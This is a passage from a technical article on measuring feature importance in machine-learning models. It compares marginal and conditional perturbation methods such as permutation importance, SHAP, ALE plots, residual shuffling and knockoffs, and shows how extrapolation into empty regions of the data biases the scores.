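| X₇ | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 2% |
| X₈ | 0.8 | 3 | 5 | 6% |
| X₉ | 1.2 | 9 | 9 | 13% |
| X₁₀ | 1.5 | 10 | 10 | 20% |

Under the marginal target, X₁ and X₂ should stay level with X₃. Under the conditional target, they should fall almost to the bottom of the ranking, because X₂ accounts for about 80% of the variance in X₁. They did fall under the refitting and conditional measures that Hooker, Mentch and Zhou recommend, but with shuffling they rose in both the forest and the network.

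The last column partly justifies ranking X₁ high. Used alone, X₁ predicts more of the outcome than even X₁₀ does, and a tree chooses its first split on that basis. Someone choosing a single feature to collect might be content with that ranking. But a forest's permutation score moves towards what a feature predicts alone only because of the forest's errors, as in the twelve-feature simulation. The neural network also overrated the pair, although it does not use greedy splits.

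Hooker and colleagues also varied the correlation from 0 to 0.9 and the sample size from 100 to 5,000. The forests ranked the pair higher as the correlation increased. A larger sample helps little when the correlation is near 0.9, because shuffling still puts many rows where there are almost no real ones. For example, shuffling either feature puts 4% of all rows in the corner where X₁ is above 0.8 and X₂ is below 0.2, whatever the correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, about 0.8% of real rows lie in that corner, or about 17 in a sample of 2,000, which is enough for a model to learn something from. At 0.9, only about four real rows in a million do, so a sample of 5,000 will almost always have none there, while its shuffled copy will have about 200.

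### How a tree fills an empty corner

The preprint uses a smaller example to explain what the models do in such corners. The example has 200 points with two features, again correlated at 0.9, and the outcome is Y = X₁ plus noise. X₂ has no effect, so its importance in a correct model would be zero.

A regression tree divides the whole input space, including the parts with no data, into rectangles called leaves. For each leaf, it predicts the average outcome of the training rows in that leaf. A point in an empty corner therefore falls in a leaf that extends there from a region with data, and the tree predicts the average outcome of rows that may be far away.

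At the point x₁ = 0.9, x₂ = 0.1, the right prediction is 0.9. A tree that has split only on x₁ puts this point in a tall leaf covering high values of x₁. The training rows in that leaf sit near the top, where both features are high, so the tree predicts close to 0.9. A tree that has split only on x₂ puts the point in a wide leaf covering low values of x₂. The training rows in that leaf sit at the far left, where both features are low, so the tree predicts close to 0.1. The two trees are almost equally accurate on real rows, because x₁ and x₂ are nearly the same there.

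A tree may well split on x₂, the useless feature. When there are only two features, the R package *randomForest* by default considers one at random for each split of a regression tree, so about half the splits have to use x₂. Most trees use both features, and their leaves in the corner extend into different parts of the data.

Hooker and Mentch use the notion of *potential nearest neighbours* to describe which training points can supply a prediction. A training point is a potential nearest neighbour of a new point if some tree could put both in one small leaf, which requires a rectangle that contains the two points and few or no others. In the middle of a dense cloud of data, only points close by qualify. But a rectangle with one corner at (0.9, 0.1) and the opposite corner at a training point near the diagonal, such as (0.5, 0.5), is almost empty, and the same is true for training points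 near (0.3, 0.3) or (0.7, 0.7). Training points with outcomes anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9 can therefore supply the prediction at (0.9, 0.1), and the forest averages over them.

The resulting prediction falls somewhere in between and depends on x₂, although the outcome does not. Hooker and Mentch averaged 100 forests and drew the contours, the lines along which the prediction is constant. The true function's contours are all vertical, but the forests' contours bend away from the vertical as they leave the data. When shuffling x₂ moves a row off the diagonal, the prediction changes, the loss rises, and x₂ gets a positive score. The stand-in scored 0.45 for the same reason in the forest described earlier, where half the trees relied on X₁ and half on the stand-in.

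### Why both correlated features gain

This explains how a useless feature can get some of a useful feature's importance, but not why the scores of both X₁ and X₂ rose in the ten-feature simulation, where the two matter equally. Suppose the outcome is X₁ + X₂ and the two features are nearly identical. Half the trees use only x₁ and predict 2x₁, and half use only x₂ and predict 2x₂. Each tree is badly wrong in the corners, but the forest's average prediction is x₁ + x₂, which is right everywhere. Shuffling then gives each feature its correct marginal score.

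Hooker and Mentch acknowledge the gap and add another cause. Because X₁ and X₂ are positively correlated, their joint effect on the outcome is larger than that of two independent features, and trees split more often on at least one of them. More splits reduce what they call edge bias. A leaf at the upper end of a feature's range predicts the average of its rows, which is too low for the highest of them, and a leaf at the lower end predicts too high. This makes the fitted effect of every feature flatter than the true one, especially when the leaves are wide. X₃ gets fewer splits than X₁, so its effect is flattened more.

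Edge bias occurs on real rows as well as shuffled ones, so it is not extrapolation. Part of the gap between X₁ and X₃ must come from the forest underestimating the effect of X₃ in regions with plenty of data. Keeping every row realistic would not remove that part, though a better-fitting model might.

The way software computes the score can add to the gap. *randomForest* measures the rise in error separately for each tree and then averages. In the example with trees predicting 2x₁ or 2x₂, if each feature has a variance of 1, the linear formula gives a rise in loss from shuffling x₁ of 2 × 2² = 8 in the trees that use it and 0 in the others. The average is 4, but the correct score is 2. The tree-by-tree score is too high because it counts each tree's errors in the corners in full, when they would cancel if the predictions were averaged before measuring the loss.

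These explanations also imply that correlation doesn't always raise a feature's score. If the coefficient of X₂ were −1, the effects of X₁ and X₂ would nearly cancel on real rows. Each alone would predict very little of the outcome, trees would seldom split on either, and shuffling them would do little harm to the predictions. Under a correct model, both would still get the same score as X₃. Hooker and Mentch make the general point that the direction and size of the bias depend on the learning method, the dependence between the features and the shape of the response. In their simulation, permutation importance favours the correlated features, which push the outcome in the same direction.

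### Neural networks scatter

The preprint gives a different explanation for neural networks. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks, each with 20 hidden nodes, on the same kind of two-feature data and computed how much their predictions varied at each point. The networks agreed near the diagonal but diverged widely away from it. Hooker and Mentch compare this to fitting a high-degree polynomial, which can follow the data closely and then swing up or down beyond them.

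Such scatter raises importance scores even if the networks are right on average. Write a network's prediction as the true value plus an error that varies from one training run to another, with mean zero and variance v(x). At any point x, the expected squared loss is the noise in the outcome plus v(x). Shuffling the useless x₂ leaves the true value x₁ where it was, so the expected rise in loss is

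importance of x₂ = (average v over shuffled rows) − (average v over real rows)

This is positive whenever the networks' predictions differ more in the corners than near the diagonal. Squaring turns random error into apparent importance because errors in either direction increase the loss.

If the networks' errors are independent, averaging the predictions of 100 networks cuts v(x) by a factor of 100 and removes most of the false importance. Averaging 100 forests leaves the contours bent because every forest tends to make the same mistake. Repeating the *shuffle* reduces neither kind of error, since every repeat uses the same fitted model.

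The explanation has become standard. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* treats the extrapolation problem as well known and cites Hooker and colleagues. It is less clear how much extrapolation matters outside simulations. In one real-data example, Borgonovo and colleagues found that it had little impact on the importance scores of either a neural network or a random forest.

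### The same fault in plots

Partial dependence plots have no loss in them, but they query the model at the same kind of invented rows. With two features, the height of the curve for feature 1 at the value x₁ is

PD(x₁) = (1/N) Σᵢ f(x₁, xᵢ₂)

Apley illustrates this problem using 200 points spread evenly along the line x₂ = x₁, with normal noise (standard deviation 0.05) added to both features. At x₁ = 0.3, real values of x₂ lie mostly between about 0.16 and 0.44. But the formula averages over x₂ from roughly 0 to 1, so about 70% of the predictions used for this point on the curve come from regions with hardly any data. Apley credits Hooker with a similar example from 2007.

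This does no harm for a linear model, because every term except bⱼxⱼ averages to a constant and the plot is a straight line with slope bⱼ. With a forest, any mixing of the effects of x₁ and x₂ carries over to the plot. If Y = X₁ and the forest in effect predicts 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, the curve for x₁ has half its true slope, and the curve for x₂, which should be flat, has a slope of 0.5. A reader of the two plots would conclude that the features matter equally.

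The partial dependence curve is the average of the separate curves in an individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) introduced ICE plots in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, mainly to expose interactions. In one of their simulations, the outcome falls with X₂ when X₃ is negative and rises equally steeply when X₃ is positive. The partial dependence curve is nearly flat, so X₂ wrongly appears to have no effect, but the separate curves clearly rise or fall. Goldstein and colleagues also argued that ICE plots help to reveal extrapolation. In several of their plots, a dot on each curve marks the feature's real value in that row, so a reader can see how far the curve extends from that value.

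A dot on a curve doesn't show where extrapolation begins. Hooker and Mentch drew each curve as a solid line only where the data were dense, within two standard deviations under the copula they had used to generate the features. The curves followed the true relationship fairly well near the data but could be very different from it elsewhere. At a correlation of 0.9, for example, a row with x₂ = 0.1 has plausible values of x₁ only from about 0.02 to 0.39, so more than 60% of its curve is extrapolation. With real data nobody knows the copula, so finding the limits again requires an extra model to estimate how x₁ depends on the other features.

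Hooker and Mentch warn that averaging only the solid parts could mislead badly, by attributing changes due to x₂ to x₁. At low values of x₁ the average would include only rows with low x₂, and at high values only rows with high x₂. If the outcome is X₁ + X₂ and the features are nearly identical, the resulting curve for x₁ has a slope of 2, not 1. Apley, who calls such a curve a marginal plot, compares the error to leaving a relevant variable out of a regression.

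His own remedy, the accumulated local effects (ALE) plot, averages *changes* in the prediction instead of the predictions themselves. When the model is smooth, the curve is

ALE(x₁) = ∫ E[ ∂f/∂x₁ | X₁ = z ] dz − a constant

with the integral running from the bottom of the feature's range up to x₁. In practice the analyst cuts the range of x₁ into short intervals. For each row in an interval, the analyst moves x₁ from the lower end to the upper end, records how much the prediction changes, and averages these changes within the interval. Adding up the averages from left to right gives the curve. No row moves further than the width of its interval, so the model hardly needs to extrapolate. Since x₂ stays fixed while x₁ moves, its effect cancels out of each difference, and in the example with X₁ + X₂ the slope is 1, as it should be. The method needs fewer model runs than a partial dependence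 plot and works for trees, which have no derivatives, because it uses differences.

Hooker and Mentch suspected that the problem extends to counterfactual explanations. These describe changes to an input that would have altered a decision, and the changed input may be as unrealistic as a shuffled row. Methods that use only small changes around real data points avoid extrapolation but can miss important effects. For example, if a prediction jumps at a threshold with no observations nearby, the model appears flat around every real row.

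### Hooker's weighted decomposition

The concern goes back to *Generalized functional ANOVA diagnostics for high-dimensional functions of dependent variables* (2007), in which Hooker objected that the usual diagnostics give too much weight to a function's behaviour in regions of very low probability. His alternative starts from the functional ANOVA (analysis of variance), which writes a complicated function as a sum of simpler ones:

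f(x) = f₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) + …

Here f₀ is a constant, each fⱼ is the effect of one feature, each fⱼₖ is what a pair of features adds beyond their separate effects, and so on up to the full set. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) traces the idea to Hoeffding's 1948 work on independent inputs, which Stone in 1994 and then Hooker extended to dependent ones.

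When the features are independent, f₁ is the average of f over all the other features, minus the overall mean. That is the partial dependence curve, shifted to be centred on zero. A partial dependence plot therefore shows the main effect that the feature would have in an imaginary population where the features had the same individual distributions but no dependence. Hooker's version uses the real population. To isolate the effect of feature 1, it finds a function f₁ of that feature and a function f₋₁ of all the others that together come as close as possible to the model:

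minimise ∫ ( f(x) − f₁(x₁) − f₋₁(x₋₁) )² p(x) dx

The density p(x) measures how common each combination of values is. A poor fit adds a lot to the model's average error where data are plentiful, little where they are sparse, and nothing where they cannot occur.

In the example of the four patients with clinic visits, trees A and B disagreed only about pregnant men, who have zero density, so the weighting removes those predictions from the integral. The remaining predictions are one visit for a man, two for a woman who isn't pregnant and ten for a woman who is. Both trees now have the same description, in which being a woman adds one visit and pregnancy adds eight.

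Hooker's decomposition is demanding because the analyst has to estimate p(x), an estimate Hooker and Mentch thought unlikely to be accurate with many features, and fit f₋₁, a function of nearly all the inputs, just to get f₁. A simpler method is to fit an additive model, which has only single-feature terms, to the black box's predictions on real rows. This needs no density estimate or invented rows, but it leaves out interactions between features. Apley considered his ALE plots much faster to compute than Hooker's decomposition and better suited to visualising effects.

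Two papers from 2026 make the decomposition easier to compute in particular settings. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* gives a closed formula for features that take a limited number of values. For continuous features, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, construct an explicit set of building-block functions, so that only the coefficients need to be estimated. Their result requires the joint density to stay above some positive minimum throughout a rectangular region. This rules out data with impossible combinations, as well as the Gaussian copula of the ten-feature simulation, whose density shrinks to zero in the empty corners.

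Hooker's weighting makes sense for describing a relationship in the population that produced the data. Hooker and colleagues concede that auditing a fixed model is a different task. In an audit, a forest's prediction in a corner with no data is a fact about the forest, just as Tree A's prediction for pregnant men was about Tree A.

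## The case for marginal perturbation: explaining the model as it is

Defenders of marginal perturbation start with auditing a fixed model, a task that Hooker and colleagues set aside. Someone who has to approve, repair or challenge a particular model wants to know how that model uses its inputs. Shuffling a column deliberately breaks its correlation with other columns, which is a property of the data, so that any change in the predictions must come from the shuffled column.

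### The reliance of a fixed model

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, call their version of permutation importance *model reliance*, to make clear that it describes a prediction model and not the process that generated the data. They take the model f as given and draw two rows, a and b, independently from the population. The feature of interest comes from row a, and everything else, including the outcome, comes from row b:

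model reliance on feature j = E[ L(Yᵇ, f(Xⱼᵃ, X₋ⱼᵇ)) ] / E[ L(Y, f(X)) ]

A value of 1 means the loss stays the same, and a value of 2 means it doubles. Values below 1 are possible because a model that has the direction of a relationship wrong may predict better with scrambled values. Ordinary permutation importance uses the difference between the two losses instead of their ratio, and many of the paper's results hold for both measures.

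Breiman used a single random shuffle, whereas Fisher and colleagues average over every pairing of two different rows. They also change the inputs of the whole model rather than of each tree, which avoids the inflated tree-by-tree scores of *randomForest*.

With f fixed, extrapolation bias disappears by definition, because the target consists of f's own predictions. Only sampling error remains.

For the same reason, Fisher and colleagues reject refitting as a measure of what a model relies on. In a small simulation with two features, the loss of one classifier rose 3.47-fold when they switched the values of X₁. A second classifier, trained without X₁, had a reliance on X₁ of exactly 1, meaning that the switch did not change its loss. Refitting compares the accuracy of these two classifiers, so it doesn't measure how much either one relies on X₁. Fisher and colleagues call what it measures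 "algorithm reliance".

### A range across equally good models

Two analysts with the same data may train models that are equally accurate but rely on different features. Fisher and colleagues therefore also consider a class of models, such as all linear models with coefficients below some limit. They define a Rashomon set as every model in the class whose expected loss is at most a chosen amount ε above that of a reference model. The name comes from Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event. *Model class reliance* is the range from the lowest to the highest model reliance in the set.

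If even the top of the range is low, no accurate model in the class needs the feature, and an analyst can drop it with little loss of accuracy. If the bottom is high, every accurate model must use it. Correlated features tend to have wide ranges because a model can predict well by relying on either one.

In the example of the four patients with clinic visits, suppose a model is right about every real patient and predicts p visits for a pregnant man. Shuffling pregnancy then raises the average squared loss by 16 + (p − 1)²/8. The increase is 16 for Tree B, where p is 1, and about 26.1 for Tree A, where p is 10. A model with p = 41 would also fit the data perfectly, but its loss would rise by 216. Accuracy on real patients puts no limit on p, so the top of the range depends on which models the analyst admits to the class.

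Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a proprietary score used in US courts to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. They could not inspect COMPAS, so they trained flexible models to predict its scores from public criminal records in Broward County, Florida. They then computed how much the accurate models could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and their possible proxies were probably not the dominant factors in the score. This conclusion assumes that at least one accurate model in their class relies on race and sex to the same degree as COMPAS does, which nobody outside the company can check.

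The paper also defines a conditional version of the score, for analysts who want to know, for example, how much a model that predicts promotion relies on information in wealth that age does not already provide. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that impossible combinations of feature values can influence the ordinary score but not the conditional one. They kept the ordinary version as their base case because it is simpler and the conditional one is harder to estimate. One of those colleagues, Cynthia Rudin, later co-authored the 2026 paper by Borgonovo and colleagues, which calls measures based on unrestricted permutation "flawed due to extrapolation errors".

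### Setting an input is not observing a feature

Fisher and colleagues describe model reliance as the effect of an intervention on the data. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) develops the idea of intervention into an argument that marginal replacement is correct and conditional replacement is a mistake.

They were writing about SHAP, a popular method for explaining single predictions that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. SHAP starts from one row x and divides the difference between f(x) and the model's average prediction among the features. To do so, it needs to know what the model would predict if it had only some of the inputs. Write S for the inputs it has and R for the rest. The missing inputs can be averaged out in two ways:

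marginal: E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

conditional: E[ f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S ]

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional average but computed the marginal average as an approximation, which is exact when the features are independent. Other researchers then tried to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional average more accurately. Janzing and colleagues objected that the definition was wrong and that the marginal average was the right one to compute.

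1. A feature of a person or object is distinct from the value that the algorithm receives. A patient's sex is one thing and the entry in the "sex" column is another. They normally agree, but someone could change the entry without changing the patient.
2. The algorithm computes its output from the entries, so the entries cause the output. This is true whatever causes what in the world outside the computer.
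3. To measure the effect of some entries, one must set them to chosen values, not select the rows where they already have those values. Those rows usually differ in other ways too. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for setting a variable is do(X_S = x_S).
4. Changing one entry leaves the other entries alone. They keep their usual joint distribution, including their correlations with one another.

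It follows that

E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

and the right-hand side is the marginal average.

Only one of the four patients, a woman, has "yes" in the pregnancy column. Both trees predict ten visits for her, so the average prediction among rows with "yes" is the same for both. Setting the column to "yes" for everyone gives an average of 10 for Tree A but 5.5 for Tree B, which still predicts one visit for each man. The intervention shows that the trees use the column differently, which observation can't show because the trees agree on every real patient.

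The argument has influenced the SHAP software. One of SHAP's authors explained in a GitHub comment that the package breaks the dependence between features for causal reasons, not because it assumes independence, citing the paper by Janzing and colleagues. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version for tree models, use the marginal average by default.

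### Credit for a feature the model never uses

SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs using the *Shapley value*, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a payoff among cooperating players. It starts with no inputs known, reveals them one at a time, and credits each with the resulting change in the expected prediction. An input's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order. These values always add up to the difference between f(x) and the average prediction.

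Janzing and colleagues apply this to the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which ignores its second input. Both features are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and they are always equal. For a row where both are 1, the expected predictions are:

| Inputs known | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The methods differ only when x₂ alone is known. The marginal method fills in x₁ at random, so the expected prediction stays at 1/2. The conditional method fills in x₁ = 1, because x₂ = 1 implies it.

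In the marginal column, revealing x₁ adds 1/2 in either order and revealing x₂ adds nothing, so the credits are 1/2 and 0. In the conditional column, whichever input is revealed first adds 1/2 and the other adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each gets 1/4, so x₂ receives half the credit even though the model never uses it.

A feature the model doesn't use can receive credit even if it is not a perfect copy of one the model does use. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) gives a formula for linear models with two standardised features. For f(x) = x₁ and a correlation of r, the conditional credits in a row where both features equal 1 are 1 − r/2 for x₁ and r/2 for x₂. At a correlation of 0.5, the unused feature x₂ gets a quarter of the credit.

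Rozenfeld also shows that, with two features, the conditional credits are the average of two causal accounts, one in which X₁ affects X₂ and one in which X₂ affects X₁. Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional method treats correlation as causation and is fundamentally unsound. This conclusion follows if a reader takes the credits as effects of the inputs. But 1/4 also correctly measures how much an observer learns about the model's prediction from each value, averaged over the two orders in which the values can be revealed.

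Janzing and colleagues support their argument with experiments on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone recordings of human movement. They defined an input's true contribution as its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean, and the marginal credits came closer to this than the conditional ones. However, that formula is the marginal Shapley value for a linear model, so the experiments measure how far apart the two methods are but cannot show which is right. The experiments also avoid the problem of extrapolation because they use only linear models.

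### The argument from axioms

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) reached the same conclusion about unused features shortly before, without causal language. Users often justify Shapley values by a theorem that no other way of dividing credit satisfies a short list of reasonable axioms. One of these, the Dummy axiom, requires that a player (here, a feature) that never contributes gets no credit. The conditional method applies this axiom to the table of expected predictions, where knowing x₂ makes a difference, rather than to the model f, which ignores x₂. The theorem still holds, but it doesn't guarantee, as users expect, that a feature the model ignores gets no credit.

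Sundararajan and Najmi tested this on data from 442 diabetes patients. Their linear model used only three of the ten features: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. The conditional method also gave credit to the other seven. They warn that in a fairness audit, a protected feature that the model does not use could appear to influence its decisions. Others consider such credit useful. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) explain in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that it can help to expose a model that uses a stand-in for a protected feature, as when lenders discriminate by neighbourhood.

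Part of the problem in the diabetes data came from estimation. Sundararajan and Najmi computed the conditional averages from patients with exactly the same values, and with continuous measurements there may be no others. If all of a patient's values are unique, the first one revealed identifies the patient and receives all the credit, so every feature ends up with an equal share whatever the model does. Averaging over patients with similar values reduces the problem, but the credits then depend on how similar the patients have to be. A better estimate of the conditional distribution could fix this, but it would not remove the credit for unused features, which appears in the binary example even though the distribution is known exactly.

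Sundararajan and Najmi's alternative, Baseline Shapley, fills in the missing inputs from a single reference row that the analyst chooses. They prove that it is the only method satisfying a longer list of axioms that apply to f itself. Averaging the result over reference rows drawn from the data gives the marginal method. They concede that mixing two rows can produce unrealistic inputs, such as a photograph in which some pixels have turned black.

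The Dummy axiom, which requires zero credit for any input that f ignores, does not settle which method to use. The requirement makes sense if the explanation should be about f, but that is what defenders of marginal perturbation are trying to show. Someone who wants to know which features carry information about the prediction has no reason to accept the axiom in that form.

### What carries over to permutation importance

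The objection to conditional Shapley values does not apply directly to conditional permutation importance. To compare the two methods, let the outcome in the binary example equal X₁, so that the model f(x) = x₁ is always right. Shuffling x₁ changes its value in half the rows on average, and each change adds 1 to the squared loss.

| Method | Score of X₁ | Score of X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley value, row with both features at 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
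| Conditional Shapley value, same row | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Marginal permutation importance | 1/2 | 0 |
| Conditional permutation importance | 0 | 0 |

X₂ gets its Shapley credit when no other input is known, because x₁ can then be inferred from it. Permutation importance instead changes one input while all the others are present, so a feature that the fixed model does not use scores zero however the analyst chooses the replacement values.

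But conditional permutation also gives zero importance to X₁, the only input the model uses, because X₂ determines it. From conditional scores alone, an auditor could not tell which of the two columns the model uses, or whether it uses either. The same happens with any feature that others duplicate.

Marginal perturbation can show whether a model uses a feature, provided the auditor measures how far the predictions move rather than how much the loss rises. Borgonovo and colleagues cite a proof by Verdinelli and Wasserman that a marginal index based on predictions is zero if and only if the model does not depend on the feature. The loss, however, can stay the same even when the model does depend on it. Suppose f(x) = x₁ and X₁ is noise unrelated to the outcome. Shuffling x₁ changes almost every prediction but leaves the expected loss the same, because the shuffled values are as unrelated to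 the outcome as the original ones.

### Interventions that never happen

Critics can accept that setting an input is a well-defined operation and still object that it asks about cases that will never arise. In the binary example, the marginal method evaluates the model on rows where the two features differ, and there are no such rows. The four models below all predict 0 when both features are 0 and 1 when both are 1, so no real row can distinguish them. Their marginal credits for a row with both features at 1 are nevertheless very different:

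| Model | Credit to X₁ | Credit to X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1/2 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1/2 |
| x₁ · x₂ | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 11x₁ − 10x₂ | 5.5 | −5 |

The conditional method gives 1/4 and 1/4 for all four models. A defender of marginal perturbation would reply that the models differ and that an explanation should show how. A critic would say that differences that can never affect a decision are not worth explaining.

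Kumar and colleagues give an example that also weakens the fourth step of the causal argument. Suppose a model has inputs X₁, X₂ and X₃, where X₃ is the product of the first two. Software calculates X₃ before the model runs, so anyone who changed x₁ in practice would change x₃ as well. Changing x₁ alone is still possible in theory, but it describes the model without the system around it. Kumar and colleagues do not favour the conditional method either, and they call the choice a catch-22 because that method requires extra modelling.

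Rozenfeld regards extrapolation as a practical problem caused by sparse data or by models that extrapolate badly, not as a flaw in the marginal method. Rozenfeld expects that analysts can often at least partly fix such problems, even when some combinations of feature values are impossible, but leaves the fixes to later work.

Some strange inputs occur in practice. A clerk may tick the wrong box, a sensor may fail, or an applicant may lie about one item on a form. Each of these changes one entry without changing the person or the other entries, which is the intervention that Janzing and colleagues describe. Fisher and colleagues list related uses for importance scores, such as deciding which features to measure with high precision and finding conditions under which a model may fail. For these purposes, the model's prediction for a pregnant man matters because such a record may appear in the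 database. Even so, shuffling creates such rows far more often than clerical errors would.

Under stricter conditions, the causal argument also has implications for the data behind the model. Fisher and colleagues consider a yes-or-no treatment and a model equal to the true average outcome for each combination of treatment and patient characteristics. Model reliance on the treatment then increases with the size of its average effect and with how much the effect varies between patients. The result assumes that the measured characteristics account for everything that influences both treatment and outcome. It also assumes that every kind of patient has some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated, so switching the treatment can never create an impossible row.

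Blöbaum and Minorics, who wrote the 2019 paper with Janzing, later accepted part of the criticism. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) still treats intervention as the right way to fix an input, but discards the resulting rows that fall off the data manifold. In the binary example, this brings back the result that Janzing and colleagues had objected to. Once x₂ is set to 1, the only permitted row also has x₁ = 1, so each feature again gets a credit of 1/4.

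## Replacing a feature with values that fit the rest of the row

Taufiq and colleagues let an intervention create impossible rows and then discard them. Conditional perturbation avoids creating such rows, provided the analyst knows how the feature depends on the others. Strobl and colleagues' grid was an early attempt at this for random forests. Newer methods work with any model, but they have to estimate that dependence, and errors in the estimate can produce unrealistic rows again.

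### The total Sobol index

Even a perfect sampler needs a definition of what its score should equal. The usual answer is the *total Sobol index*, which comes from the study of computer simulations. Write m(x) for the best possible prediction, which is the average outcome among all cases with features x. Then

total Sobol index of feature j = E[ Var( m(X) | X₋ⱼ ) ]

This quantity is how much the best prediction still varies when every feature except Xⱼ is held fixed, averaged over the population. Some authors divide it by the variance of the outcome to express it as a share of that variance.

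This is the remaining variance in the result of Borgonovo and colleagues mentioned earlier. Under squared loss, a feature's conditional importance for a perfect predictor is twice the index. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2026) shows that refitting without the feature estimates the index itself, so the factor of two in the earlier two-feature example holds generally. With unlimited data and perfect models, the two approaches would therefore rank features identically.

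A fitted model f is never perfect. If the replacement values come from exactly the right distribution, a short calculation gives

conditional importance of feature j = 2 · E[ Cov( m(X), f(X) | X₋ⱼ ) ]

When f equals m, the covariance is a variance and the score is twice the index. When Xⱼ adds nothing to the other features, m does not vary once they are fixed, so the covariance is zero whatever f does with xⱼ. Exact conditional replacement therefore gives a useless feature a score of zero even when the model fits badly. It does not correct the scores of useful features. If a forest estimates the effect of Xⱼ at half its true size, the score is also half what it should be.

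### Shuffling residuals

The simplest sampler splits a feature into a part that the other features predict and a remainder, and shuffles only the remainder. Fisher and colleagues proposed this for their conditional version of model reliance. Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023) generalized it in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*. They train a random forest to predict Xⱼ from the other features, subtract the predictions from Xⱼ, shuffle the resulting residuals among the rows, and add them back to the predictions.

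The table works through the arithmetic for five invented children. The least-squares line for their heights is 80 cm plus 6 cm for each year of age. The last column uses the same reordering as the residual shuffle, but applies it to whole heights instead of residuals.

| Age | Height | Expected height | Residual | Shuffled residual | New height | Height after ordinary shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
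| 4 | 107 | 104 | +3 | −2 | 102 | 138 |
| 6 | 112 | 116 | −4 | +3 | 119 | 107 |
| 8 | 129 | 128 | +1 | +2 | 130 | 154 |
| 10 | 138 | 140 | −2 | −4 | 136 | 112 |
| 12 | 154 | 152 | +2 | +1 | 153 | 129 |

The ordinary shuffle makes the four-year-old 138 cm tall, while the residual shuffle makes the child 102 cm tall. Suppose a model predicts these children's weights exactly and adds half a kilogram for each centimetre of height at a given age. The ordinary shuffle raises the model's average squared loss by 145.6, and the residual shuffle by 4. Averaged over all possible shuffles, the increases are 147.4 for the ordinary shuffle and 3.4 for the residual shuffle.

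The method assumes that the residuals have the same distribution whatever the values of the other features. In *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) prove that the new values converge to the right conditional distribution if this assumption holds and the regression converges to the true one. Jointly normal features satisfy the assumption, but Du and colleagues call it restrictive in general. For example, heights vary more among twelve-year-olds than among four-year-olds, so shuffling residuals between them would make some four-year-olds implausibly tall or short.

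For some kinds of dependence, the method is no better than ordinary shuffling. Suppose X₁ is symmetric around zero and X₂ is its square. For any value of X₂, X₁ is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the best regression of X₁ on X₂ predicts zero in every row. The residuals are then the original values of X₁, so shuffling them is the same as shuffling X₁.

With yes-or-no features, shuffling the residuals can also produce impossible values. Among the four patients with clinic visits, a regression of pregnancy on sex predicts ½ for each woman and 0 for each man. The residuals are ½, −½, 0 and 0, so after the shuffle a man may have a pregnancy value of ½ or −½. Chamma and colleagues also describe a variant that avoids fractions by drawing the new value from the training values in the matching leaves of the forest.

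### Converting to normal scores first

Shuffling residuals can also push a continuous feature outside its range. Borgonovo and colleagues show this with two features that are uniform between 0 and 1 and linked by a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.95. In a row with X₂ = 0.98, the expected value of X₁ is about 0.97. A residual of +0.12 is ordinary in the middle of the range, but if the shuffle moves it to this row, the new X₁ is 1.09, which no real row can have.

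They fix this by shuffling residuals on a different scale. They replace each value with its *normal score*, the value at the same percentile of a standard normal distribution. They then regress the scores of Xⱼ on the scores of the other features, shuffle the residuals, add them to the expected scores, and convert the results to the original scale. In the same row, the normal score of X₂ is 2.05 and the expected score of X₁ is 1.95. The ordinary residual from the middle of the range is now +0.31. Adding it gives a score of 2.26, which converts back to an X₁ of 0.99. New values always stay within the observed range because the method changes only a value's percentile.

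Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new rows have the same distribution as the real ones if a Gaussian copula describes the dependence between the features. This is a weaker assumption than joint normality because each feature can have any continuous distribution. But the features must still be jointly normal after they are converted to scores. If X₁ is normal and X₂ is its square, the regression on the scores again predicts zero in every row, so the result is an ordinary shuffle. The conversion also works poorly for a binary feature, because it has only two distinct values and most of its percentiles are tied.

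### Knockoffs

Barber and Candès introduced knockoffs in 2015 to select features while limiting the share of false discoveries, and Candès and colleagues extended them in 2018. Watson and Wright (2019), in *Testing Conditional Independence in Supervised Learning Algorithms*, use them as replacement values. A set of knockoffs contains one artificial column for each feature and must satisfy two conditions:

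- **Swapping:** exchanging any group of features with their own knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all the columns, real and artificial, unchanged.
- **No new information:** the knockoffs are independent of the outcome once the real features are known.

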